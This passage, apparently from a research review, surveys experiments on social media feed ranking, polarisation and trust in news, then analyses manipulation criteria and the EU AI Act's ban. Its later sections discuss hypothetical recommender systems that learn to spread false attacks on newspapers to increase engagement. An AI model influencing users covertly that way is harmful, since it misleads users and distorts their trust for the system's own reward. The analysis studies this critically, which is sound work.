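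The persistence theory also needs an explanation for why users of the chronological feed still changed when they were switched to the ranked one. Because X started people on the ranked feed, many of these users had presumably used it before. If its effects were permanent, switching it on again should have added little. Perhaps these users had left it quickly, or the effects fade over a year or two, or the ranking had changed since Elon Musk bought the company. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities, which have different implications for how much harm a feed can do over a decade.

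Persistence through followed accounts seems the better explanation of the X results, because the researchers directly observed one of its steps in the changed chronological feeds. This explanation is less certain for the Meta results, because users may find new accounts in different ways on Meta's platforms.

### Reordering the feed instead of removing it

Researchers can also change how a feed ranks posts instead of removing the ranking. Piccardi and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, tested this on X without the company's help. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted each batch of about 35 posts before it appeared. A language model identified the political posts, and the software moved those that expressed hostility to the other party or anti-democratic attitudes up or down the feed. Showing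 people less of this material for ten days reduced affective polarisation by the equivalent of 2.1 degrees on a 100-point scale of warmth towards each party.

This experiment tests the effect of hostile content more directly than switching between ranked and chronological feeds does, because it keeps almost everything else the same. It shows that the order of posts can affect how people feel about the other side, but not how much X's own ranking contributes, since the researchers chose which posts to move and how far.

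Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used the same technique on Facebook, X and Reddit at once. They assigned 9,386 American desktop users at random to the normal feeds or to one of five alternatives, which ran for up to six months around the 2024 election:

- Uprank Bridging moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as curiosity, compassion and reasoning.
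- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic did the same and also moved down insults, threats and moral outrage.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaced some political posts with ones that went against the usual image of a party, such as a prominent conservative praising a Democrat.
- Diverse Approval replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
- Add News inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets across the political spectrum.

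Together, the alternatives reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 SD. The gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and the other party averaged about 40 degrees and narrowed by 1.5 degrees, though that change alone is not significant at the 5% level. Of the five alternatives, only Add News (−0.044 SD) and Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic (−0.042 SD) had significant effects individually. When people who had used X in the two weeks before the experiment are excluded, the pooled estimate falls to 0.015 SD and is no longer significant. X may have accounted for much of the change, though the difference between the two estimates could also be due to chance.

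Of these experiments, Add News came closest to putting outside sources back into a feed. It matched news posts to the topics each person already read about, drew half of them from moderate outlets and a quarter from each side of the political spectrum, and limited them to 15% of what the person saw. Polarisation fell, but people did not become better at recognising true headlines. They also reported worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.068 SD on an index of questions such as whether they had seen anything that affected them badly or learned anything useful. Stray and colleagues suggest that the news itself may have been upsetting, or that it replaced posts people valued. A platform that wanted to expose its users to more newspapers would have to accept some dissatisfaction or find a better way to do it.

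The alternative rankings reduced use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and use of Reddit by 0.20, but increased use of X by 0.32, from an average of about three minutes. Diverse Approval was the exception, reducing use of X by about half a minute. X's own ranking therefore did not seem to maximize the time these users spent there, which is evidence against the idea that a deployed recommender has already found and exploited every way of holding attention.

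The fall in polarisation was almost the same size as in the Facebook and Instagram deactivation study, although the two studies used somewhat different measures. Allcott and colleagues estimated a change of −0.031 SD for Facebook and described it as close to zero because it was not significant after they corrected for testing several outcomes. Stray and colleagues estimated −0.027 SD and reported a success, but they did not correct for testing their ten main outcomes. The results differ less than the studies' conclusions suggest, since both are consistent with a small effect. That effect equals a little over a year of the long-term rise in American affective polarisation, which has averaged 0.021 SD a year since 1978, by one estimate that Allcott and colleagues cite.

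| Experiment | Change to the feed | Participants and duration | Political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Ranked to chronological | About 23,000 on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram; three months | No significant change |
| Allcott and colleagues | No access to the platform | 19,857 on Facebook and 15,585 on Instagram; five weeks more than the comparison group | Affective polarisation −0.03 SD, not significant |
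| Gauthier and colleagues, switching on | Chronological to ranked | 1,206 on X; seven weeks | 0.12 SD more conservative on current issues; no change in affective polarisation |
| Gauthier and colleagues, switching off | Ranked to chronological | 3,759 on X; seven weeks | No significant change |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile political posts moved up or down | X users; ten days | Affective polarisation changed by about 2.1 degrees |
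| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings | 9,386 on Facebook, X and Reddit; up to six months | Affective polarisation −0.03 SD |

### What experiments on individuals leave out

Each of these experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people on platforms with hundreds of millions of users. Everyone else's feed stayed the same, and so did the posts that people wrote. *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026) argues that such experiments therefore miss how ranking changes what people post. Milli and colleagues' comparison of feeds had the same problem.

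Suppose that without any ranking, 10% of political posts would attack the press. Ranking rewards such attacks, so creators write more of them until they make up 20% of all political posts. The ranked feed also favours these attacks, so they make up 25% of the political posts it shows. An experiment that gives some users a chronological feed would compare 25% with 20% and measure a difference of five points. The full effect of ranking is 15 points, but ten of those come from the change in what creators write, which affects both groups equally. A larger sample would make the five-point estimate more precise but would not detect the other ten points.

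Effects can also spread from person to person. Stray and colleagues cite evidence that less polarised users like and share less polarising posts, so changing everyone's feed might have a larger effect than their experiment found. They also could not alter feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. But wider effects could also work in the opposite direction. Allcott and colleagues note that if a whole population left Facebook, news outlets might change what they cover and people might find information in other ways, with unpredictable results.

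The 2020 Facebook experiments were also limited by their duration. They changed users' feeds for three months, but many of those users had probably had ranked feeds for most of a decade, and the experiments couldn't supply a comparison group who had spent those years without ranking. Small effects that build up slowly, such as the accumulating nudges Russell describes, would already be present in both groups on the first day.

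A platform could measure more of the full effect by changing the ranking for a whole country and leaving it unchanged in a similar one. Creators who write mainly for the first country would then have a reason to adapt, and new users there would join without seeing the old feed. This comparison would have far fewer units than an experiment on individuals, and an election or a scandal in one of the countries could easily obscure the effect of the new ranking.

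## Whether feeds change trust in outside sources, and whether distrust keeps people on the feed

Few of the experiments that changed people's feeds measured trust in the news. In two Meta studies that did, trust in news sources stayed about the same when people left the platform or saw fewer posts from sources that repeatedly spread falsehoods. In a European experiment, trust in journalism rose when people followed news outlets on Instagram or WhatsApp. None of these three studies directly tested whether distrust keeps people on a feed.

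Chaslot's argument, applied to a ranked feed, combines three claims that need different evidence:

- Posts that attack a source lower people's trust in it.
- Ranking shows people more of these posts than they would otherwise see.
- People who trust outside sources less spend more time on the feed.

If attacks on newspapers lower people's trust in them, and feeds' ranking spreads those attacks, then feeds reduce trust in newspapers. But training a feed to increase engagement rewards this effect only if people who distrust newspapers also use the feed more.

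### Ways to measure trust

The cheapest way to measure trust in outside sources is to ask a general question. *Where Americans Get and Trust Political Information* (Shin, 2026) reports on an October 2025 survey that asked 2,954 Americans how much of the time they trusted political information from traditional media, social media and AI chatbots. In that survey, 37% trusted traditional media most of the time or just about always, and 20% trusted social media that often. But "traditional media" covers Fox News, CNN and the local paper, so if a feed raised someone's trust in Fox by ten points and lowered their trust in CNN by ten, their answer might not change.

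Questions about individual sources avoid this problem. Allcott and colleagues asked how much people thought they could trust political information from each source on a list, and scored the answers from 0 ("not at all") to 1 ("a great deal"). The answers alone don't show whether the trust is deserved, so researchers can compare a person's trust in reliable outlets with their trust in unreliable ones. Suppose someone rates a good newspaper at 0.7 and a hoax site at 0.3. If both ratings fall by 0.1, the gap is still 0.4, although the person trusts the newspaper less. If only the hoax site's rating falls, the person has become a better judge of sources. Researchers therefore need to report both the gap and the separate ratings, and someone has to decide which outlets are reliable.

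In a related test, people try to pick out true headlines. This measures belief in particular stories, and a person can recognise a true story without trusting the newspaper that published it.

People's use of news is an unreliable measure of their trust in it. According to Shin, 73% of Republicans had used traditional media in the past week, though only about a quarter trusted it. In the deactivation study, people who left Facebook said they got less political information from online news outlets and from network, cable and local television, yet their trust in news sources did not change. A researcher who saw only the drop in news use might have concluded that their trust had fallen.

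Interviews can show what people mean when they say they distrust the news. For the Reuters Institute's *Snap judgements*, researchers interviewed 100 people in Brazil, India, the UK and the US who distrusted most news organisations, and asked them to respond to what they saw on Facebook, WhatsApp and Google. Because everyone in the sample already distrusted the news, the interviews can't show whether the platforms contributed to their distrust.

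### What happened to trust in the field experiments

Leaving Facebook lowered people's trust in political information from Facebook by 0.040 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram also lowered trust in Instagram. Neither affected trust in other news sources. Allcott and colleagues suggest that time away made people more aware of how much poor information they had been seeing.

The study was large enough to detect a change of 0.040 SD in trust in Facebook, so it would probably have detected a similar change in trust in newspapers. What we can infer about earlier damage depends on how quickly trust recovers. In the simple model described earlier, people who still read a newspaper regained 10% of their lost trust each day, and people who had stopped reading it regained 2%. After five weeks, the readers would have recovered about 97% of their lost trust and the others about half. Facebook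 could therefore have lowered trust in newspapers by up to about 0.04 SD at the faster rate, or 0.08 SD at the slower rate, without the study showing a clear recovery.

The experiment in *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* removed posts from pages, groups and websites that fact-checkers had repeatedly caught publishing falsehoods. The misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu writes in a commentary for UTS, *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), that trust in media was one of ten outcomes on each platform, and that none changed. There was no change among the heaviest consumers of this material either, though the estimates for them are less precise.

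The change to the feed was small, removing about three of the 250 posts that the average Facebook user in the study saw each day. The company's emergency election measures were also already reducing falsehoods in everyone's feed, by around 24% according to one estimate cited in the UTS commentary. The fact-checkers' list probably missed many attacks on the press, because a site can claim every day that journalists despise its readers without publishing anything a fact-checker would rate as false.

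The European experiment showed people more news rather than fewer falsehoods. For *Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust*, Altay, Hoes and Wojcieszak (2025) asked 3,395 people in France and Germany to follow two accounts on Instagram or WhatsApp for two weeks and turn on notifications. One group followed news organisations, and the other followed accounts about cooking, cinema or art. The news group learned more about current affairs, became better at telling true stories from false ones, and came to trust journalism more. They did not spend less time on the platforms, according to UC Davis' *Mainstream News in Your Feed Sharpens Fact-Checking Skills*.

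Most of the other large experiments don't help with this question. Gauthier and colleagues surveyed X users about their political opinions, use of X and life satisfaction, but reported no results on trust in the news. The main results of *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* and of Guess and colleagues don't cover it either. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* describes another of Meta's 2020 experiments, which removed political ads from some users' feeds for six weeks. The experiment found no effects on polarisation, knowledge or the perceived legitimacy of the election, but the paper doesn't list media trust among its outcomes.

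Stray and colleagues asked about trust in other people but not in the news, even though one of their alternative feeds added news posts. They report a 1.7-point rise in trust in people on a 100-point scale. A higher number on the printed scale means being more careful with people, so interpreting the result as a rise in trust assumes that they reversed the answers before analysing them.

| Experiment | Change | Trust in news sources |
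|---|---|---|
| Allcott and colleagues | No Facebook or Instagram for five weeks longer than the comparison group | No effect |
| *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* | About 70% less exposure to repeat publishers of falsehoods for three months | No measurable effect |
| Altay and colleagues | Following two news accounts for two weeks | Rose |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's ranking on or off for seven weeks | No result reported |
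| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings for up to six months | Not measured |
| *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* | No political ads for six weeks | No result reported |

### Whether attacks on a source lower trust in it

None of these experiments tested whether seeing attacks on a particular newspaper makes people trust it less. The closest evidence is a television study, cited by Allcott and colleagues, in which researchers paid Fox News viewers to watch CNN for a month. Afterwards, the viewers reported less trust in Fox. Watching a rival for a month can therefore change people's opinion of a source they chose. But CNN may have had this effect by covering stories that Fox had left out, without criticising Fox.

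Warnings from strangers seem to have less influence. *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* tested labels that showed experts' ratings alongside articles, using ratings from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. On average, the labels did little to improve the quality of the news people read. The study also cites a meta-analysis in which interventions based on source credibility were among the weakest ways of correcting misinformation. A poor rating is a mild attack on a source, and people evidently don't drop a source just because an unfamiliar organisation tells them to, though they might listen to a commentator they have followed for years. The study's main results also concern reading habits and false beliefs, and trust could have changed without either of those changing.

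The experiment by Altay and colleagues suggests that a feed could affect trust without showing any attacks on news organisations. Seeing news organisations' work for two weeks raised trust in journalism, so seeing less of it, as users of X's ranked feed do, might lower trust. But the participants in France and Germany had agreed to follow the news and receive notifications about it, which may affect people more than a few extra posts in a crowded feed.

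There is moderate evidence that people's trust in a source depends on what they see from it or its rivals. The evidence that attacks in an ordinary feed lower trust is weak, mainly because researchers haven't tested this directly.

### Whether ranking shows people more attacks

Ranking clearly affects how much news people see. The best demonstration is a YouTube experiment by Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024), in *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*. They first built 8,600 automated browsers that replayed the viewing histories of 215 real people, and used them to find out how many news videos a browser had to play before YouTube started recommending more news. The news came from 39 outlets that a ratings company, Ad Fontes Media, had judged reliable and fairly balanced. (Yu and colleagues note that such companies use different criteria but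 generally agree on how outlets compare.)

They then recruited 2,142 frequent YouTube users for a month. In the first week, a browser extension only recorded what YouTube recommended and what people watched. For the next two weeks, it played news videos in a background tab for one group, so that YouTube's software would treat these users as interested in news. A second group saw a banner about the benefits of following the news, with a link to YouTube's news section. YouTube stayed the same for a third group.

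The background videos led YouTube to recommend more news, and people watched more of it. The effect continued after the extension stopped playing the videos. Conservatives in particular got a more politically varied selection. The banner had no detectable effect. Yu and colleagues also found that recommendations affected viewing more than viewing affected later recommendations. This is evidence against the view that feeds only reflect users' existing tastes, at least for news. However, the background videos didn't change participants' political attitudes or the accuracy of their beliefs, and the reported outcomes don't include trust in the media.

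It is less clear whether ranking favours attacks on the press. In an audit of Twitter, Milli and colleagues found that its ranking favoured hostility to the other political side. Many partisans regard newspapers as part of the other side, so attacks on them may well have benefited too, but the researchers did not count these. YouTube seems to differ, since its recommendations were less anti-establishment than what real users chose to watch.

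So there is good evidence that ranking amplified hostility on Twitter and some evidence against a similar effect on YouTube, but no direct count of attacks on news sources on either platform. Such a count would be fairly easy to make, because a language model could search the posts that Gauthier and colleagues have already collected for accusations that a news outlet lied.

### Whether distrust increases time on the feed

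The incentive to lower trust depends on the claim that distrust keeps people on the feed, which has the least support. If the claim is true, some people should spend less time on the feed when their trust in outside sources rises. In the experiment by Altay and colleagues, which comes closest to testing this, trust in journalism rose but time on the platforms did not fall.

But the expected effect was so small that the study could easily have missed it. Suppose the experiment raised trust by five percentage points, each point moves 1% of news reading from the platform to outside sources, and people spend ten minutes a day on news. Time on the platform would then fall by half a minute a day. If daily use typically varies by 30 minutes between people, a comparison of two groups of 1,700 has a standard error of about one minute. The news accounts were also on the platforms, so participants could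 act on their new trust without leaving.

The YouTube experiment has the same limitation. People watched more news and spent as much time on YouTube as before, which suggests that recommending news doesn't reduce watch time. But a CNN report watched on YouTube counts towards that time, so the experiment doesn't test Chaslot's claim, which is about people who might otherwise have gone to CNN's own site or turned on the television.

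As the claim predicts, users who switched to X's ranked feed saw far fewer posts from news organisations, and their engagement with X rose by 0.14 SD. But they also saw more entertainment and more popular posts, which could explain the rise without any change in trust. Stray and colleagues' alternative feed, which added news, seemed to reduce time on Facebook and Reddit but increase it on X, so even the direct effect of showing people news probably differs between platforms.

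Some evidence suggests that people use a platform less after they come to distrust it. Participants who had left Facebook trusted its political information less, and after the experiment they used it for 23% less time than the comparison group. On Instagram the difference was 15%. But five weeks without an app also breaks a habit, and the 0.040 SD loss of trust seems too small to explain much of the 23% fall. Even if distrust of a platform drives people away, it doesn't follow that distrust of newspapers would make them use it more.

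Shin's survey is mild evidence against the claim that distrust keeps people on the feed. More than half of Democrats trusted traditional media, compared with about a quarter of Republicans, yet more Democrats had got political information from social media in the past week (79% against 72%). Among adults under 30, 89% had done so, compared with 62% of those aged 65 and over, though about four in ten people in every age group trusted traditional media. If distrust were a major reason for using feeds, groups that used them more would probably have lower trust. But these groups differ in many other ways, and the survey measured how often people got political information from social media, not how long they spent there.

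The evidence that distrust keeps people on feeds is therefore very weak, though experiments of this size can't rule out a small effect.

### A trial of all three claims

A good trial would vary the feed and people's trust in outside sources separately. It could start by recording the ranked and chronological versions of each participant's feed for two weeks. Comparing the number of attacks on news outlets in the two versions would show whether ranking puts more of these attacks in people's feeds.

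For the next three months, software would move posts attacking news outlets lower in the feeds of a random half of the participants, without changing the number of posts from the outlets themselves. If the attacks lower trust, this half should end up trusting the outlets more than the other half does.

Separately, a random half of all participants would get a weekly email showing how often several newspapers' checkable claims turned out to be right. The rest would get an email that mentioned the same newspapers but not their accuracy, so that a reminder to read them could not explain the result. If distrust keeps people on the feed, those whose trust rises should start getting less of their news there. Turning people against accurate newspapers would be a more direct test but hard to justify ethically, so the trial has to assume that gaining trust and losing it have opposite effects of similar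 size.

To measure trust, researchers could show participants ten recent claims from a named newspaper, ask how many had proved correct, and pay a small bonus for accurate estimates. This would roughly measure trust as the probability that a report is accurate. The bonus would discourage people from giving a low number just to express dislike. Asking the same question about unreliable sites would show whether participants had become better at judging sources or just more trusting.

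The number of people needed in each group is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 − *r*²) / *d*²

Here *d* is the smallest effect worth detecting, in standard deviations, and *r* is the correlation between participants' answers before and after the trial. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 from an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. In the earlier experiments, affective polarisation changed by about 0.03 SD. Detecting a change that small requires about 17,400 people in each group if researchers ask about trust only at the end. If they also ask at the start and the answers correlate at 0.7, the number falls by 49%, to about 8,900.

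Because every participant takes part in both comparisons, about 17,800 people would be enough for both, provided that the emails and the altered feed don't change each other's effects. The trial would have to enrol more people than that, because some would drop out. About 90% of participants in the Facebook deactivation study completed its main final survey, and at that rate the trial would need to enrol about 20,000 people. In Stray and colleagues' study, which relied on a browser extension, 16,823 people completed the first survey and 3,739 the last. At that rate the trial would need to enrol about 80,000.

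A browser extension would also miss what people do on their phones. Jaidka, Lelkes and colleagues, in *Supplementary Materials for The Elite Effect*, describe a phone app that shows users an altered version of their X timeline. They measured media trust and news avoidance in a 28-day experiment, so this kind of study can evidently include such questions. But only 1,214 people entered its three groups, and about half dropped out, leaving roughly 200 in each. A study of that size with no baseline measure would usually miss any effect smaller than about 0.28 standard deviations.

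Even 17,800 people would be far too few to detect a change in total use of the feed. Suppose the emails raise trust by 0.03 SD, or 0.75 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 25. Under the earlier assumptions of ten outside news visits a month and 1% of them moving for each point of trust, the feed would lose 0.075 visits per user per month. If monthly visits have a standard deviation of 60, that loss is 0.00125 SD, and detecting it would take about 10 million people per group. Past use predicts future use very well, but even with a correlation of 0.9, adjusting for past use would only reduce the number to about 1.9 million per group.

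The trial would be more practical if researchers recorded where people go when they want news and measured only the feed's share of those visits. If that share has a standard deviation (SD) of 30 percentage points across people, a fall of 0.75 points is 0.025 SD. With a baseline correlation of 0.7, detecting it would take about 12,800 people per group, or 25,600 in total. Researchers could then learn whether distrust moves people from newspapers to the feed, but not whether those people spend more time on the feed overall.

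Only a platform could run the version with millions of people. The lead academics who worked with Meta on its 2020 studies took no money from the company and had the final say over the text. But according to the UTS commentary, the project's independent evaluator called the arrangement "independence by permission" and warned against using it as a model.

### What European researchers can request

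The EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers apply for non-public data without a platform's invitation. The detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025 and cover platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, including harm to public debate and elections. Researchers apply through a national regulator and must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and protect the data. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets.

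Under the rules, researchers can request data such as records of what individual users saw, data used to personalise recommendations, and the results of A/B tests. With these, a European team could count attacks on newspapers in real feeds. It could also look for past tests in which one version of a feed showed more news than another, and check whether people used that version less over the following months. But the rules do not require a platform to run new experiments or survey its users, so if a company has never asked users whether they trust newspapers, researchers will have to survey users themselves.

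## When a change in trust is manipulation, and how it relates to polarisation

If a trial showed that a feed lowers its users' trust in a newspaper, people could still disagree about whether the feed had manipulated those users. A newspaper that makes many mistakes deserves less trust, and readers who learn of the mistakes are better informed. Philosophers also dispute what manipulation is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, people often describe it as influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion. This seems too broad, because it may include influence that isn't manipulative. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out that graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking fit the description, since they give smokers no new information, but don't clearly seem manipulative.

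### Four criteria and three feeds

Carroll and colleagues don't offer a definition of their own. They describe four features that existing definitions draw on, and discuss how to look for each in an AI system:

- Incentive: influencing people raises the reward the system gets in training.
- Intent: the system behaves as though it were planning how the influence will serve its objective. This implies nothing about whether it has a mind.
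- Covertness: people are unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
- Harm: the influence leaves people worse off than they would otherwise have been.

Three feeds could each lower trust in a newspaper. The first shows accurate reports of the newspaper's errors. The second is myopic and spreads false claims that the newspaper invents stories, because those claims get clicks. The third has a long horizon and spreads such claims because it has learned that they increase later use of the feed.

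| Criterion | Accurate reports of errors | False attacks, myopic feed | False attacks, long-horizon feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive to lower trust | Only if later visits count and distrust raises them | No | Yes, if distrust is why users return |
| Intent | No sign of it | No | Yes for later visits, unclear for distrust |
| Covertness | Users can check the reports but can't see how the feed chose them | Users don't know why they see the attacks | Users don't know why they see the attacks |
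| Harm | Probably none, if the choice of reports is fair | Unwarranted distrust | Unwarranted distrust, and the feed favours attacks with lasting effects |

The long-horizon feed comes closest to manipulation, but even there intent is hard to establish. Carroll and colleagues discuss one definition, by Hal Ashton, under which a system intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. The feed can meet all these conditions for later visits, but it may not meet them for distrust, because clicks don't show why people click. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of two students who click on the same student politics content, one out of interest and the other because friends appear in the photos. A feed could likewise learn that attacks on newspapers bring people back without representing why. The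 earlier test of retraining the feed on users whose trust cannot change would show whether its behaviour depends on distrust.

Dropping intent from the definition would make it too broad. A feed that showed one false attack while trying out posts at random would then count as manipulative if the attack happened to be covert, harmful and good for engagement. Carroll and colleagues think such a case looks more like an accident.

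The myopic feed has no incentive to lower trust, but it might still manipulate people into clicking. Carroll and colleagues suggest that angry posts and clickbait may spread partly because recommenders learn to exploit people's immediate reactions to them. This manipulation would be over within seconds, and the lost trust would be a side effect. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that a human manipulator needs only an aim and recklessness about how to achieve it. By that standard, managers could be manipulating users if they knew that their feed was spreading lies about a newspaper and left it alone because use was rising, even if the software had no intentions.

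Whether a recommender's influence is covert depends on what users would have to know about it. Nearly everyone knows that software ranks their feed, but hardly anyone knows which posts it favours because they bring people back, and the engineers may not know either. Carroll and colleagues say that someone who is aware of an influence and agrees to it has been persuaded, not manipulated. But labelling a false post "we chose this post to keep you here" would not make it true. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) also warns against tying manipulation too closely to covertness, which it describes as a good proxy that sometimes backfires.

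### Distrust that a source deserves

Making someone feel guilty is a familiar manipulative tactic, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that it may not be manipulative if that person is planning something seriously immoral. The same reasoning applies to making someone distrust a source. Suppose a newspaper is right about 80% of the claims readers could check, and one reader thinks the figure is 95%. If a feed shows this reader real errors by the newspaper and their estimate falls to 82%, they are better off.

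This remains true if the feed also gains visits. Carroll and colleagues give the example of software that chooses the order of maths exercises. It has an incentive to change what students believe, and would be useless if it didn't. If all intentional influence counted as manipulation, this software would be manipulative too.

Accurate reports can still mislead. As Carroll and colleagues observe, someone who doesn't want you to board a plane can tell you about real plane crashes. Suppose two newspapers each publish 1,000 checkable claims a month, and one gets 50 wrong while the other gets 200 wrong. A feed shows 20 true reports of errors by each, because that is how many its users will click on. Readers then see the same evidence against both papers, even though one is right 95% of the time and the other 80%. If the feed showed a tenth of each paper's errors, readers would see 5 and 20, and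 could tell which paper was worse. So a feed that reports only real errors is harmless only if what it shows depends on how many errors each paper makes.

### Three standards for judging lost trust

The most direct standard is whether trust tracks the source's accuracy. Its weakness is that people can arrive at the right level of trust for bad reasons. If a newspaper is right 80% of the time, and false attacks lower a reader's estimate of its accuracy from 95% to 80%, the estimate is now correct, but only by chance. The best reply is to consider how the reader's trust would change if the newspaper's accuracy were different. The same lies would have lowered trust in a paper that was right 95% of the time, so this reader's trust isn't tracking accuracy. This test is harder to apply, because researchers have to compare several newspapers or vary what people see. They also need someone to decide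 which claims to check, since a paper can be reliable on the weather and poor on medicine.

Another standard is whether users would endorse the process if they learned how it worked. Carroll and colleagues suggest something similar for preferences. A platform could ask people how much time they want to spend on it next month, and ask after a change whether they approve of the change. But the feed may have shaped their answers. Someone in an echo chamber who believes that a newspaper lies will probably approve of whatever led them to that belief.

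But people can judge a process separately from its conclusion. Someone can think a newspaper is terrible and still resent learning that the evidence against it was invented and that software chose it to keep them watching. Researchers could also ask people what kinds of influence they would accept before they use the feed, and compare their answers with later ones. This helps less with users who refuse to believe the evidence was false. Carroll and colleagues add that some users' wishes conflict with platforms' interests, and that granting certain wishes might be unethical.

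One could instead compare users' trust with what it would have been without the feed. Like a baseline of initial trust, this one can count a justified correction as a departure, just as it counts the damage done by lies. "Without the feed" is also ambiguous. Carroll and colleagues list random recommendations, reverse chronological order, a competitor's recommender and no platform at all, and each could give a different result.

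The best defence of this standard is that it is meant to measure influence, not to show whether the influence was good. In the earlier work on safe shifts, Carroll and colleagues treat a large departure from the baseline as a reason to investigate. Their ideal baseline is a person who can see and process all available information and has full control over how their preferences develop. Nobody can observe such a person, so they use random recommendations instead. Such a person would presumably trust newspapers about as much as newspapers deserve, so a comparison with this ideal would be much closer to the accuracy standard.

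When a user loses trust in a source, the best test of whether the distrust is warranted seems to be whether the user's trust tracks the source's accuracy. The best test of whether the feed treated the user fairly seems to be whether the user would endorse the change. Showing that the feed was responsible still requires a comparison with how much the user would have trusted the source without the feed. Distrust can fail the accuracy test without any manipulation, as in the models where people judge sources by their own biased reasoning.

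### Three ways in which people can diverge

Researchers often measure polarisation instead of trust, but a feed can affect one without the other. Belief polarisation means that opinions on a question move further apart, and affective polarisation means that political camps dislike each other more. Trust diverges when people's estimates of the same source's accuracy move apart. Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably. This matters little in a simulation whose users have only click rates, but merging these categories can hide an effect when studying real people.

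People's beliefs can polarise without any change in their trust in sources or any increase in dislike between them. Suppose two neighbours each think there is a 50% chance that a new bypass would reduce traffic, and both expect a transport agency's reports to be right 70% of the time. The agency has published one study in favour and one against. If the feed shows each neighbour a different study, their beliefs move to 70% and 30%. They have no reason to like each other less, and neither has learned anything about the agency's reliability, because both thought the two findings equally likely beforehand.

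A feed could increase affective polarisation alone by showing supporters of each party the rudest people in the other one. Both sides might become colder towards each other without changing their views on taxes or their trust in the local newspaper.

Users' trust in a source can diverge before their opinions do. Suppose two users hold the same opinions about a vaccine, and a feed lowers one user's trust in a health agency. A survey of their opinions about the vaccine will show no difference until the agency next reports on it. If the agency then denied a claim they both believed, their confidence in the claim would end up 11 points apart, using the numbers in the earlier Bayesian example.

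A feed can also do a lot of damage without making people's trust diverge. If it lowers everyone's trust in a good newspaper from 70% to 60%, people agree about the paper as much as they did before. Trust can diverge without manipulation too, because the same report can raise one reader's trust in a source and lower another's.

A null result on one of these measures is therefore weak evidence about the others. In the experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, for example, the ranked feed changed opinions on current issues but not affective polarisation. The study of people who left Facebook and Instagram found no effect on trust in news sources. That finding is informative because the researchers asked about trust directly, and it could not have been inferred from the small effects on polarisation.

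### What the EU's ban on manipulation requires

The EU's AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems. According to the German regulator, in Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, the ban has been in place since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* divides it into four conditions, all of which a case must meet:

- Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
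- The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- That behaviour causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

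There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the changed behaviour and the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* counts this as a fifth condition.

A feed ranked by machine learning almost certainly meets the condition about using an AI system. The Commission says a technique can be "purposefully manipulative" even if no person intended it, since a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training. The guidelines cite *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* on this point. This reading could cover the long-horizon feed. The myopic feed's effect on trust looks more like what the Commission calls "merely incidental" manipulation, which falls outside the ban. But that exception applies only if the provider has taken appropriate precautions where significant harm is reasonably likely. A company that knew its feed was spreading dangerous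 lies and did nothing might not qualify.

The condition on behaviour is harder to meet. The Commission requires a substantial effect, and the average effects in the field experiments were small. Authorities normally consider the average member of the affected group, but they can consider particular individuals when a system tailors its influence to each person. A feed that strongly affected a few susceptible users might meet this condition even if its average effect was close to zero. In theory, accurate posts could also count, because the guidelines draw on EU consumer law, under which accurate information may mislead people if its presentation distorts their decisions.

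The requirement of significant harm is probably the largest obstacle to applying the EU AI Act's ban on manipulation here. The main kinds of harm the European Commission lists are physical, psychological, financial and economic, and wider harm to society may add to these. Losing trust in a good newspaper does not clearly fall under any of them. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that automated political targeting could affect citizens significantly without causing significant harm in the Act's sense.

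Lies about a health agency are a stronger case. Suppose a feed learns to show worried parents false claims of a cover-up because those claims bring them back, and some of them refuse a measles vaccine they would otherwise have accepted. If a child then becomes seriously ill, the harm is physical, and the Act covers harm to other people. The European Commission's *Recital 29*, which reproduces part of the Act's introductory text, also includes harms that build up over time. Likely harm is enough, so authorities could act before a child fell ill. But they would have to show that the feed plausibly changed the parents' decision, and would probably need the company's data to do it.

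An engagement-ranked feed could therefore break the ban, but probably only in a case like this one. The Commission wants the ban read narrowly because fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. But its guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice ultimately decides what the Act means.

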